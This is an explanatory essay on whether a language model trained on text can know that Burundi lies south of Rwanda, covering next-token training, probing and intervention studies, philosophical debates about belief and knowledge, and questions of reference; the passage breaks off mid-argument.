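# Can a language model trained on text know that Burundi is south of Rwanda?

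## The Rwanda question and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text. Engineers train one by adjusting billions of numbers until the probabilities fit a very large body of writing, called the corpus. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are built on such models, and they get most school geography right. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this amounts to knowing any geography, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they disagree about what "know" and "causal" mean.

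An example that recurs in this dispute comes from *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London. Alice asks Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an invented question-answering program built on a language model, and BOT gives the same answer. Alice could naturally say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan argues that "know" has a different sense in each case, because predicting a sentence is different from knowing the fact it states. He kept the example in the 2024 version, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

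### Next-token prediction

The bare model is the trained network alone, without a chat window, a search engine or a memory of earlier conversations. It consists of a fixed procedure for calculating and the numbers (the weights) set during training. It takes in text and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Burundi" may well take two tokens, say "Bur" and "undi". The probability of the whole name is then the probability of "Bur" after the given text, multiplied by the probability of "undi" after the same text plus "Bur". For simplicity, the figures below treat the name as one token.

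Training goes through the corpus passage by passage. The training program takes the opening of a passage, computes probabilities for the next token, looks up which token the author in fact wrote, and changes the weights by tiny amounts in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them. Suppose a passage begins "The country to the south of Rwanda is". With invented figures, the probabilities might develop like this:

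| Next word | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Tanzania | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Uganda | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| all other words together | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the author wrote "Burundi", this penalty is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91 early on and −ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15 later. If those eight words appeared in the corpus a hundred times, ninety times before "Burundi" and ten times before "Tanzania" (which lies to the east), the average penalty would be lowest for a model that gave the two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. This would be so even if the ninety authors were wrong, because the formula doesn't take into account whether a sentence is true.

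In a real corpus, an exact run of eight words may occur a handful of times or never, so a model that only stored what followed each run would do badly on new text. A model gets lower penalties if its weights carry over something from other sentences, such as that Burundi's northern neighbour is Rwanda, or that a bus left Kigali, the Rwandan capital, and drove south to the border. Whether the weights carry over patterns of words or something more like a map is an empirical question.

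A bare model continues text, and dialogue, as in plays and film scripts, is a more common kind of text than a question followed directly by its answer. So in Shanahan's account, BOT puts a hidden introduction before whatever Alice types. The introduction describes a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives two sample exchanges, one about 2+2 and one about Einstein's birthplace. Alice's question and the agent's name follow, so the most likely continuation is the agent's reply.

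### Looking inside the network

The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. In Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023, each layer produces a list of 4,096 activations for every token. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations depend on the text, so "Jordan" produces different activations after a sentence about Amman than after one about basketball.

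An older technique, the static word embedding, gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Researchers compute these lists from co-occurrence, meaning how often words appear near each other, so words that appear near similar words get similar lists. The single list for "Jordan" therefore blends the country with the basketball player.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit in order to predict some property. For latitude it has the form

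latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b,

where the a's are the activations at the end of a city's name. The researchers choose the w's and b so that the sum comes out near −1.9 for Kigali, near −3.4 for Bujumbura in Burundi, and so on through a long list of cities, and then they try the same weights on cities they held back. The property need not be a number: *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to sort 10,000 sentences by whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. One hazard is that a probe can score well by memorising which word goes with which label. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give the words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success with the real ones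 is weak evidence about the model.

In an internal intervention, researchers change a model's activations or weights and record what happens to the output. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen and colleagues planned one for cities. In their example, they take the activations for Tokyo, push them towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, and check whether a classifier attached to the last layer now assigns the city to Argentina instead of Japan. They compare the result with the effect of random changes. If the later layers use location to work out the country, the classifier's answer should match the altered coordinates.

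### From BOT to a current assistant

BOT is modest by the standards of 2026. Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training data lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for the first and largest stage. A further stage uses instruction data (requests paired with good replies), human-preference data (people's judgements of which answer is better) and reinforcement-learning data. In reinforcement learning the model produces attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

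Shanahan considered training on human feedback in 2022 and thought that it changed little. On his account, the result is still a model of which words are likely to follow which, adjusted to favour words that raters approve of. That description fits less well when the model is rewarded for solving tasks with checkable answers, because training then favours success at the task rather than text that matches the corpus or pleases raters.

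Products also connect the model to a search engine. The software runs a query and places the retrieved pages in the model's input, and the model continues from there. When such an assistant names Burundi, the word may come from an atlas site the software just fetched, so the correct answer is poor evidence of what the model learned in training. Similarly, a model that has processed images of scanned maps did not get its geography from text alone. This is one reason researchers still run experiments on older models such as Llama-2, which Meta trained on text. Another is that Meta published the weights, which people outside the company need in order to examine or change the activations.

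### Three things that "causal" can mean

People who doubt that language models know geography often say that the models have only correlations. In a newsletter post about experiments that had recovered the locations of cities from a model's activations, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". The contrast between correlation and causation can express at least three separate complaints, and an experiment that addresses one may not address the others.

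**A causal path from the places to the words.** When Bob says "Burundi", his use of the word traces back, through a teacher or a map, to a country in Africa. Shanahan worries that such a path may be missing in models that take images, since a model may print "dog" because of a kennel in the picture, with the dog itself playing no part. He grants that the computation has its own causal structure, but this differs from a causal relation between words and the things they are about. A model trained on text does have a causal path of a sort, a long one that runs from the border to surveyors, then to atlases, authors and the corpus, but it stops when training stops. In 2019 Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega. A bare model whose corpus ends in 2017 will still complete "The capital of Burundi is" with "Bujumbura".

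Even if a probe recovers the latitude of Bujumbura from a model's activations, the network may not use latitude when it completes the Rwanda sentence. Raphaël Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls probing "fundamentally correlational" because a probe gives only an upper bound on the information the model could be using. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) makes the same point about features that are easy to decode but play no active part in the output. Researchers have to change an internal state to find out whether it has a causal role.

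Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that probes find for birth years. They gave it 8,000 prompts, each a person's name followed by "was born in 19", and fitted probes for the birth year to the activations at the end of the name. Then, in the run for someone born in the 1920s, for example, they replaced the activation along a probe's direction with its value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, the predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. For the probe that fitted the data most closely, it hardly moved, and the average squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights matched the birth years less closely, but swaps along its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

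The reason lies in the arithmetic of fitting. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions, the weight that a probe gives to each direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the birth year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of people and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a trace of covariance. A covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10; with λ/n set to 1, the weight drops to about 0.001. So the idle direction was an artefact of how the researchers had fitted the probe, and the model does use something about birth years, although swaps that remove only half the error give partial control at best. (Emneby and colleagues also picked the strength of the penalty by looking at the effect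 of the swaps, so the better probe did not find its direction entirely unaided.)

Ordinary testing on new data would have caught the idle probe in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 on the people used for fitting to 0.38 on others, while the penalised probe's error stayed near 0.28. The same test would have missed the idle probe in a small artificial network that Emneby and colleagues also studied, because there it was about ten times more accurate on new data than the probe whose direction the network used.

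*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a wider gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. The study covers six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with eight copies of each saved at different points in training. A probe could recover the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest copy on. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and copy, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction of the same length. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and its tasks had nothing to do with maps. Xun also deliberately chose a weak edit, a single addition at one place in the network, so the null results do not establish that the models ignored the variable. But they make it hard to treat a good probe score as evidence that a model uses the variable.

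**Causal knowledge** is knowledge of what would follow from an intervention, an action that sets a variable in the world, as opposed to observing its value. Someone with this knowledge can say that if Burundi closed every crossing from Rwanda, lorries from Kigali to Bujumbura would have to go through Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and that Burundi would still lie to the south. A model could learn from text that reports of border closures tend to come with reports of quarrels between governments, without any grasp of what closing a border does. Burundi did close the border in January 2024, and a recent corpus may contain reports of the consequences, so a fair test would need a change that nobody has written about.

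A model could pass one of these tests with the Rwanda sentence and fail another. One model might have memorized the whole sentence from a geography textbook. Its use of "Burundi" traces back to the country through the textbook's author, but it has no internal state for latitude that its answer could depend on, and it can't answer a question about lorries. Another model might have been trained on a fictional gazetteer whose author placed countries by rolling dice and happened to put Burundi south of Rwanda. Changing this model's internal coordinates might change its answers, and it might even work out detours correctly, but no causal path runs from the real border to its answer.

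Or suppose a model trained on ordinary text does use latitude to answer the question, so that it names some other country when researchers shift its state for Burundi northwards. It could still fail at the detours, since ordering places from north to south requires no knowledge of roads or border posts. Another model could handle the detours well without using the direction that a probe has found for latitude, because it computes the answer in a different way. Shifting its state along that direction would show that the direction has no role, but the model might still be using location elsewhere in the network.

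## The argument that predicting the sentence is not knowing the fact

Shanahan's argument about Burundi doesn't depend on what researchers find inside a network. He accepts that training may produce mechanisms nobody planned, and he thinks his conclusion holds whatever they turn out to be. He reasons from the task a bare model performs, and from what people take for granted when they say that somebody knows something. He doesn't number his premises, but they come to this:

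1. At bottom, a bare model only predicts which words are likely to follow a given text.
2. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
3. Sentences that state facts are not special to the model. Only the people who wrote its corpus, or who ask it questions, connect those sentences with truth.
4. The model has no access to anything outside text against which to measure its words, and no other standard of truth, such as agreement with other speakers.
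5. So the model doesn't "really" know that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

When Bob answers Alice, he understands that a person asked the question and that his reply will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can open an atlas, ask someone better informed or argue the point with her. BOT can do none of this. Shanahan grants that asking whether BOT has beliefs at least makes sense, because BOT is a whole system that holds conversations, but he concludes that BOT has none either.

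He supports the second premise with a nursery rhyme. Given "Twinkle, twinkle", a model will probably supply "little". Nobody would conclude that the model knows a fact, because those words don't state one. He compares the rhyme with prompts about the first person on the Moon and about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. "Neil Armstrong" is true of the real Moon, while "the Shire" is true only in Tolkien's novels. People treat these cases very differently, but the model's task is the same each time.

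Shanahan agrees that a model that can answer thousands of such questions must contain knowledge in some sense, and adds that models may encode everyday knowledge that no encyclopedia captures. But he thinks that saying a bare model "knows" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech, just as it would be to say that Wikipedia knows it.

Shanahan accepts that Alice may casually say, as a figure of speech, that BOT knew the answer. She would be taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", which means interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. People do the same when they say that a phone thinks it's in the car park, and this is harmless because nobody then tries to reason with the phone. But Shanahan worries that chatbots are convincing enough for people to forget that they are speaking loosely.

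His claims are also narrower than the word "really" suggests. He uses it to ask whether we would still want to use a word like "know" once we had learned more about how the system works. He doesn't advocate a particular theory of belief or take a stand on whether a model's words have meaning. He also doesn't argue that it could never be right to describe a system built on a language model in terms of belief.

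### What "only predicts" leaves open

The first premise is true of a bare model's input and output, but we can infer very little from it about what happens in between. Similarly, knowing that a calculator lights up segments on a display is very little help in working out whether it adds.

Two programs could both give "Burundi" a probability of 0.86 after the Rwanda sentence. One stores a table of sentence openings and the words that followed them. The other stores the coordinates of each country's centre and a list of its neighbours, works out the direction from Rwanda to each neighbour, and gives the highest probability to the one closest to due south. Burundi's centre lies almost exactly due south of Rwanda's, and Tanzania's lies to the south-east. Both programs only predict the next word, and both have a training penalty of about 0.15. But if nobody has written down the answer, the table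 has no entry, while the second program can still work out the direction from the coordinates. So we can't tell from the task alone which program a trained network resembles.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the opposite inference the "redescription fallacy". An example is concluding that a model can't reason because engineers trained it to predict tokens. In their view, this mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what it does, and overlooks the later stages of training, which have other objectives.

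In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) base an argument on the later stages of training. Someone who says a language model only predicts words could go further and say it only multiplies numbers. Hardly anyone does, because engineers built and adjusted the model to predict words. But engineers then adjust chatbots to answer questions, so by the same reasoning answering questions is part of what a chatbot does. The paper compares this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. The paper still classes WD-40 as a water displacer, though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker developed it to displace water and has largely left the formula alone.

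This argument applies to chatbots, but not to the bare model, which has been trained only to predict text. Also, something can have the function of answering questions without having knowledge, as a machine that tells passengers the fare to the airport does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber don't claim that this function amounts to knowledge, and they leave open whether language models are sensitive to meaning at all.

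Shanahan discussed such further training in 2022 with a thought experiment. Suppose an astronomical number of human raters started with a network that produced random strings, and rewarded it whenever it produced something meaningful. After a very long time, the network would have abilities comparable to those of a model trained on text in the usual way. He concluded that what the finished product is like matters more than the process that made it. This is a reasonable reply to the Play-Doh argument, which depends on a product's history, but it also makes it harder to infer what a model lacks from its training to predict words.

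Another argument by Grzankowski, Downes and Forber does apply to bare models. They compare a system trained on baseball with one trained on baking. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why one can generate the names of pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and the other can generate instructions for whisking an egg. The explanation has to include what each network has learned about how words and sentences fit together. That seems right, but Shanahan can accept it, since a large enough store of baseball phrases would also explain the difference.

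Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set two tests for anyone who argues that a model has no knowledge because its training already explains its answers. Accepting the explanation without knowledge has to mean rejecting the one with it, and the explanation without knowledge has to be better. Most people think that Bob's neurons and Bob's memory of a map can both explain his answer, so it isn't obvious that token prediction rules out knowledge. Next-token prediction is also a general label. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing the Rwanda sentence could equally be called geography. On the second test, "it predicts the next token" fits every possible output, "Bolivia" as well as "Burundi", so nobody can use it to forecast which questions a model will get right.

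They think the explanations do compete in some cases. A model that reports conscious experiences has seen countless such reports in its corpus, which plausibly explains its own reports completely. A sceptic can argue the same way about Rwanda by making a more specific claim. "The model memorised this sentence" does compete with "the model knows where Burundi is", and it leads to predictions, such as that the model will do worse when the question is worded unusually. This version of the sceptic's case is much stronger, but it requires evidence about the particular model and sentence.

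Shanahan considered whether training might produce internal mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" and "belief", because they are the best way to predict text. He replied that a bare model doesn't make judgements, and that its mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of its predictions. The program with the coordinates supports part of this reply, since its answer would stay the same if the border moved tomorrow. Bob's answer would also stay the same until he heard the news. But Bob can hear the news and the program can't, so Shanahan's reply depends on the fourth premise, about having something to check against.

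He is more open to the idea that a bare model could reason. If researchers reverse-engineered one and found a mechanism that faithfully followed the rules of logic, he says, people could fully trust its deductions. A valid inference stays valid whatever its words are about, so he doesn't need to ask whether the model has access to the world, as he does with the claim about Burundi.

### Two things to know about one sentence

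Shanahan calls it a "profound category mistake" to confuse knowing which word comes next with knowing the fact. To make a category mistake is to treat something as the wrong kind of thing, as when a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries asks where the university is.

A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A tourist who reads no English could learn from a list that "Burundi" completes a certain string of letters without knowing that the string is about countries. A farmer near the border who speaks only Kinyarwanda knows what lies to the south but can't complete the English sentence. Bob has both kinds of knowledge, and he can complete the sentence because he knows the geography. So the premise separates two kinds of knowledge without showing that something which predicts well must lack the knowledge of geography. The rhyme doesn't show this either, because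 it is only an example of a prediction that succeeds without any fact behind it. In the Rwanda case there is a fact, and using it would be one way to predict well.

The encyclopedia example supports his case better. A printed atlas contains an excellent map of central Africa and knows nothing, so a map inside a network wouldn't be enough for knowledge either. Anyone who wants to infer knowledge directly from an internal map has to say what the atlas is missing. An obvious answer is that only the reader uses the atlas's map. A network that took positions from its weights and worked out an answer would be doing part of what the reader does, as a satnav does when it plans a route. Whether that is enough depends on what else knowledge requires.

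### Truth and something to check against

The third premise, that factual sentences aren't special to the model, is correct about the training formula, but a trained network may still handle Armstrong, Frodo and the little star differently. Texts about Armstrong go on to mention dates and mission reports, while texts about Frodo mention chapters and actors. A model that assigned a high probability to hobbits appearing in Surrey parish records would get higher penalties in training. Separating fact from fiction may therefore lower a model's penalties, even though nobody put the distinction into the formula. Researchers have to test whether a given model has learned to do so.

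The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. They assume for the sake of argument that the people who wrote its training corpus were mostly trying to say true things. Millions of such intentions made the corpus largely true, and training on it made ChatGPT's output largely true as well. They also compare training, which keeps weights that score well and changes those that score badly, to the natural selection that gave hearts the aim of circulating blood.

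One weakness in the comparison is that natural selection favoured hearts because they circulated blood, while next-token training favours weights because they match the text, whether or not the text is true. Cappelen and Dever quote a related objection from the philosopher Emma Borg, who holds that the norm for a language model's output is plausibility, not truth. They reply that people are also biased and often talk nonsense, yet still aim at truth. That would answer an objection about how often models are wrong, but Borg's objection is about the standard their output is meant to meet.

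Millière and Buckner also think that next-token prediction looks like the wrong kind of objective to give a network's internal states the function of representing the world. They describe a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training can give states this function. When raters prefer accurate answers, training favours internal states that contribute to accuracy. If the proposal is right, a chatbot could have states whose function is to track where countries are, while the pretrained model it came from would not.

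On the remaining premise, the fourth, Shanahan commits to a condition on belief, though he offers no full theory. He writes that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its owner can update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever object that many people are dogmatic and update badly, yet still have beliefs. This somewhat misses Shanahan's point, because he requires the ability to update, and even a dogmatic person can find out whether the kettle is empty.

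Their other reply is more interesting. They told ChatGPT about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and said that they had drawn a marble. It put the chance of red at 99.9 per cent. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered the chance to zero. A sceptic will say that it received only more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering a fact, and that people's contact with the world also runs through something, namely their sense organs. If one report seems doubtful, another can settle the doubt. (Whether text connects a word such as "Burundi" with the country itself is a separate question about reference.)

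This reply has some force for Burundi, because Bob has probably never been there. He learned the fact from a teacher or a map, and he would still know it if someone locked him in a cell without books. So knowing a fact can't require being able to check it at that moment. Shanahan can point out that Bob has checked things all his life, while a bare model has never checked anything. The marble exchange doesn't change that, because ChatGPT drew the right conclusion from what its users typed but couldn't look in the bag or ask anyone else about it.

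Cappelen and Dever themselves find it too simple to treat training as a long series of reports. The network understands no English at first, so it can't understand the corpus as reports. They also note that models reject some of what their corpus contains. They still regard the corpus as a model's contact with the world, but they need another account of how it gives the model evidence.

### What Shanahan later said he meant

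Critics had read Shanahan as a reductionist, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he denied that he had ever meant to be one. He regretted writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now say "cast as". He and Beth Singler wrote in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) that current models are surely more than "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues had coined for systems that string words together without any knowledge of what the words mean.

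The clarification rests on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which studies how people use a word instead of asking what the thing behind it is. When Shanahan says that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for a model where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word normally applies to people and other animals that act, find things out and then behave differently. In his example, someone asks you whether a pot is full of water, and you walk over, look in and report back, which a simple chatbot can't do. A bare model doesn't do anything until somebody builds it into a larger system, so he finds talk of its beliefs misleading, although he accepts talk of the knowledge it encodes.

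This softens the conclusion about Burundi from "the model doesn't really know" to something like "the word 'know' needs a caveat here". It also changes what would count as evidence. People used "fly" for birds and insects before there were aeroplanes, and nobody now adds a caveat when saying that an aeroplane flies. Shanahan foresaw in 2022 that "believes" and "thinks" might shift in a similar way as people lived with these systems. If they do, his conclusion could become outdated even if the models don't change.

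### The case for saying that it knows

Cappelen and Dever think that ordinary words like "understands" already apply literally to language models. They spend a chapter arguing that people who say ChatGPT understands their questions are neither speaking loosely nor pretending, which leaves little room for treating the intentional stance as mere shorthand. They agree with Shanahan's later view that saying a model "just" predicts words proves nothing, since a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton but is still worth a hundred dollars.

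Cappelen and Dever start from users' observation that the system answers questions. They add that mental states usually come in connected groups, so something that answers questions has probably understood them and has beliefs and knowledge to draw on. In their example, Adam asks Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the answer "Madrid". He accepts that Claude answered his question but denies that it knows the capital. Cappelen and Dever ask how Adam would find out what other people know, given that teachers set tests because correct answers indicate knowledge. They say that if Claude didn't know, its success would look like an unexplained fluke, and nobody could tell whether to rely on it next time.

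They offer this as an argument from evidence and don't claim that answering correctly is all there is to knowing. So they aren't much worried by thought experiments about systems that behave like people but have no minds, just as someone who finds Jones holding a knife over a corpse needn't worry about the bare possibility that Jones is innocent.

But there is at least one other explanation besides knowledge and a fluke. If the corpus contains "Madrid is the capital of Spain" tens of thousands of times, repetition could produce the right answer. Adam could then rely on the system more for capitals that people often write about than for obscure ones. The comparison with a school test has the same problem, because a language model may well have seen the answers in advance. Students rarely have, which is why a teacher infers knowledge from their correct answers, and the teacher withdraws that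 inference if it turns out that they did see them.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues describe a similar case, a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Their example from language models is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer when users rewrote the story so that the mother had died. They seem to have been repeating a familiar answer, but people make comparable mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. One such mistake is therefore weak evidence about what a person or a model knows, and the pattern of answers to many varied questions is better evidence.

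They settle on a more modest position than the Whole Hog. They would attribute knowledge and beliefs to chatbots unless there is good evidence against doing so, but they urge much more caution about consciousness. They also point out that whether chatbots have beliefs depends heavily on which features of human belief one treats as essential. People usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts them, and if belief requires that discomfort, a chatbot that doesn't feel it has no beliefs. A very undemanding account would grant beliefs even to a chess computer. Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to check and correct beliefs falls between these, and his critics can ask why he draws the line there. Cappelen and Dever suspect that such lines often come from judging all minds by the human case, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticizes traditional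 philosophical views for the same reason.

### Assistants that look things up

Asked which country is south of Rwanda, a current AI assistant might first answer "Tanzania", then open a map on the web and correct itself. Shanahan considered a similar system in 2022, one that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its language model to keep it accurate. He accepted that the intentional stance becomes more compelling for such a system as a whole, though the model inside it remains a sequence predictor. But he thought that when Alice looks up Rwanda, more changes than her expectations about English word sequences, because she lives in a world she shares with other speakers.

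Shanahan advised as much caution about robots that use language models as about chatbots. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model scored possible actions, such as finding a sponge, for usefulness, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which were feasible. He was cautious about such systems partly because the language model had learned from text alone and the robot used language in so few ways. By 2024 his emphasis had changed. He argued that the need for caution about the word "belief" lessens step by step from the bare model through simple chatbots, models that take images, and systems that fetch web pages or run code, up to robots and avatars.

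The assistant with the map is far along this progression. Containing a predictor no longer settles whether it knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as the electrical signals in Bob's neurons don't settle what he knows. It can also check its answer against the map, which is outside the model. It still can't walk over to the pot, but nobody learns which country is south of Rwanda by looking at the countries themselves. Alice and Bob rely on surveyors and mapmakers, as the assistant does, so they would check this fact in much the same way.

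The objection that a model is passive also loses some of its force. Millière and Buckner report Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many systems that combine a language model with tools and feedback arguably meet this standard.

An assistant can correct its answer without updating a belief appropriately. If it copies whatever page it opens, a misprinted map with Burundi in the north would change its answer as readily as an accurate one. A careful person would notice that other maps disagree. In a product with fixed weights and no saved notes, the correction also exists only in the text of that conversation, so the next user may get "Tanzania" again.

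A successful search also doesn't show that the assistant already knew the answer. But Shanahan's condition concerns whether a system can have any beliefs about the world, and the ability to check facts is relevant to that even when it isn't used. If a system could reliably find and correct its mistakes about Burundi, there would be more reason to say it believes that Kenya borders Uganda, even if it had never looked that up.

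## Whether a model's word "Burundi" refers to Burundi

When an assistant opens a map and corrects itself about Burundi, it's natural to assume that its word "Burundi" stands for the country. Philosophers call the relation between a name and the thing it names reference. When Bob says "Burundi", he refers to a country in Africa, and the patch labelled "Burundi" in his atlas refers to the same country. Meaning is broader than reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two phrases without realising this, so their meanings must include more than the planet. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although it refers to nothing.

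If the names in a model's output refer to nothing, it is hard to say that the model gets anything wrong. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give the example of a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If the model's word "Peano" referred to nobody, the statement would be false only as readers interpreted it. Likewise, "Burundi is north of Rwanda" would be no more a mistake than cracks in a wall that happened to spell it.

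### Words connected only to other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The entry for Burundi would lead to the characters for "country", "south" and "Rwanda", and their entries would lead only to more characters, never to the country itself. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He was thinking of AI programs that handled symbols by explicit rules, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a language model seems to have the same problem with lists of numbers in place of symbols.

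Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. If she asked which country is south of Rwanda, it might well send back the signals for "Burundi" without ever having encountered a country or a map.

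Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and they thought it "hopeless" to recover those intentions from the forms alone. They expected the islanders to discover the octopus eventually, for instance when one asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the islanders may never notice. Even then, the messages may have only the meaning that the islanders read into them.

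Shanahan wrote that people's words have a causal relation to the world they share, while for a model that takes images, the relation between a user's picture and the model's words is "mere correlation". A sceptic could reasonably think that the words of a model without pictures are even less connected to the world. Shanahan wrote that a text-only model's symbols have no grounding in Harnad's sense "except indirectly and parasitically", through the people who wrote the corpus.

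Harnad's remedy was to connect symbols with perception, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this is enough. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to continue the recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, and its data would contain far more information about the world than any corpus. But it would still only have processed recordings. Connecting a word with a stored image connects one representation with another, and doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a football. So photographs of Burundi wouldn't settle whether a model's word refers to the country.

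Researchers disagreed about this well before the current systems existed. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Why structure alone fits too many things

A defender of the octopus might reply that it has learned a system of relations among words so rich that only the real world fits it. The mathematician Max Newman published an argument against this kind of reply in 1928. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions.

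Suppose a network has internal states for Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi and Zambia, and that they lie along a line in that order. This matches the order of the countries from north to south, but it also matches four sisters from oldest to youngest. The objects don't even need a natural order. Given a kettle, a boot, a lemon and a stamp, we can define a relation R that holds from the kettle to each of the other three, from the boot to the lemon and the stamp, and from the lemon to the stamp. R then has the same structure as "north of" among the four countries. We can define such a relation on any four objects, so if all we know is that the states share a structure with something, we know only that it has at least four parts.

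Hilary Putnam made a related argument about truth. Let s be a function that swaps the two countries, so that s(Rwanda) = Burundi and s(Burundi) = Rwanda, and leaves everything else as it is. Suppose we interpret English so that each name refers to s of its usual referent, which makes "Burundi" refer to Rwanda, and so that "x is south of y" is true when s(x) is south of s(y). Then "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is true if s(Rwanda) is south of s(Burundi), that is, if Burundi is south of Rwanda, so the sentence is still true. If we reinterpret every other verb and adjective in the same way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Even a complete and accurate corpus would therefore leave open which country "Burundi" names. David Lewis replied that "south of" is a more natural relation than its odd substitute, and so a better candidate for what the words mean, but the pattern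 of true sentences doesn't determine which relation is more natural either.

Putnam's argument shows that an account of reference needs more than structure. It applies to people's sentences too, so it can't show that models in particular fail to refer. Two imaginary corpora are useful for checking what each account of reference adds to structure.

Suppose we copy the training corpus and exchange the names "Rwanda" and "Burundi" throughout the copy, treating each name as a single token. We start two networks from the same random weights, except that in the second we also exchange the numbers that belong to the two names. We train the first on the original corpus and the second on the altered one, with the passages in the same order. The probability that the first gives to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" equals the probability that the second gives to "Rwanda" after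 "The country to the south of Burundi is". The penalties are therefore equal, and the training program makes matching changes to both networks at every step. The finished networks contain the same numbers, except that the sets belonging to the two names are exchanged. If the first network answers "Tanzania" when asked what lies to the south of Burundi, the second gives that answer when asked about Rwanda. The second network's answer is false if its word "Rwanda" refers to Rwanda, but true if the word refers to Burundi.

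The other corpus is about Velmora, an invented country south of Drenn. Novelists write thousands of consistent texts about it, including timetables and weather reports, and never say that they made it up. A model trained on these texts could complete "The country to the south of Drenn is" as reliably as it completes the Rwanda sentence.

### Names that people pass on

Suppose Bob has heard only one thing about Burundi, that it lies north of Rwanda. The country that fits this description is Uganda, but if Bob repeats what he heard, he is wrong about Burundi, and nobody would say he is right about Uganda. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) describes a similar case. A student called Luke has read a single sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts this to a friend, he says something false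 about Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

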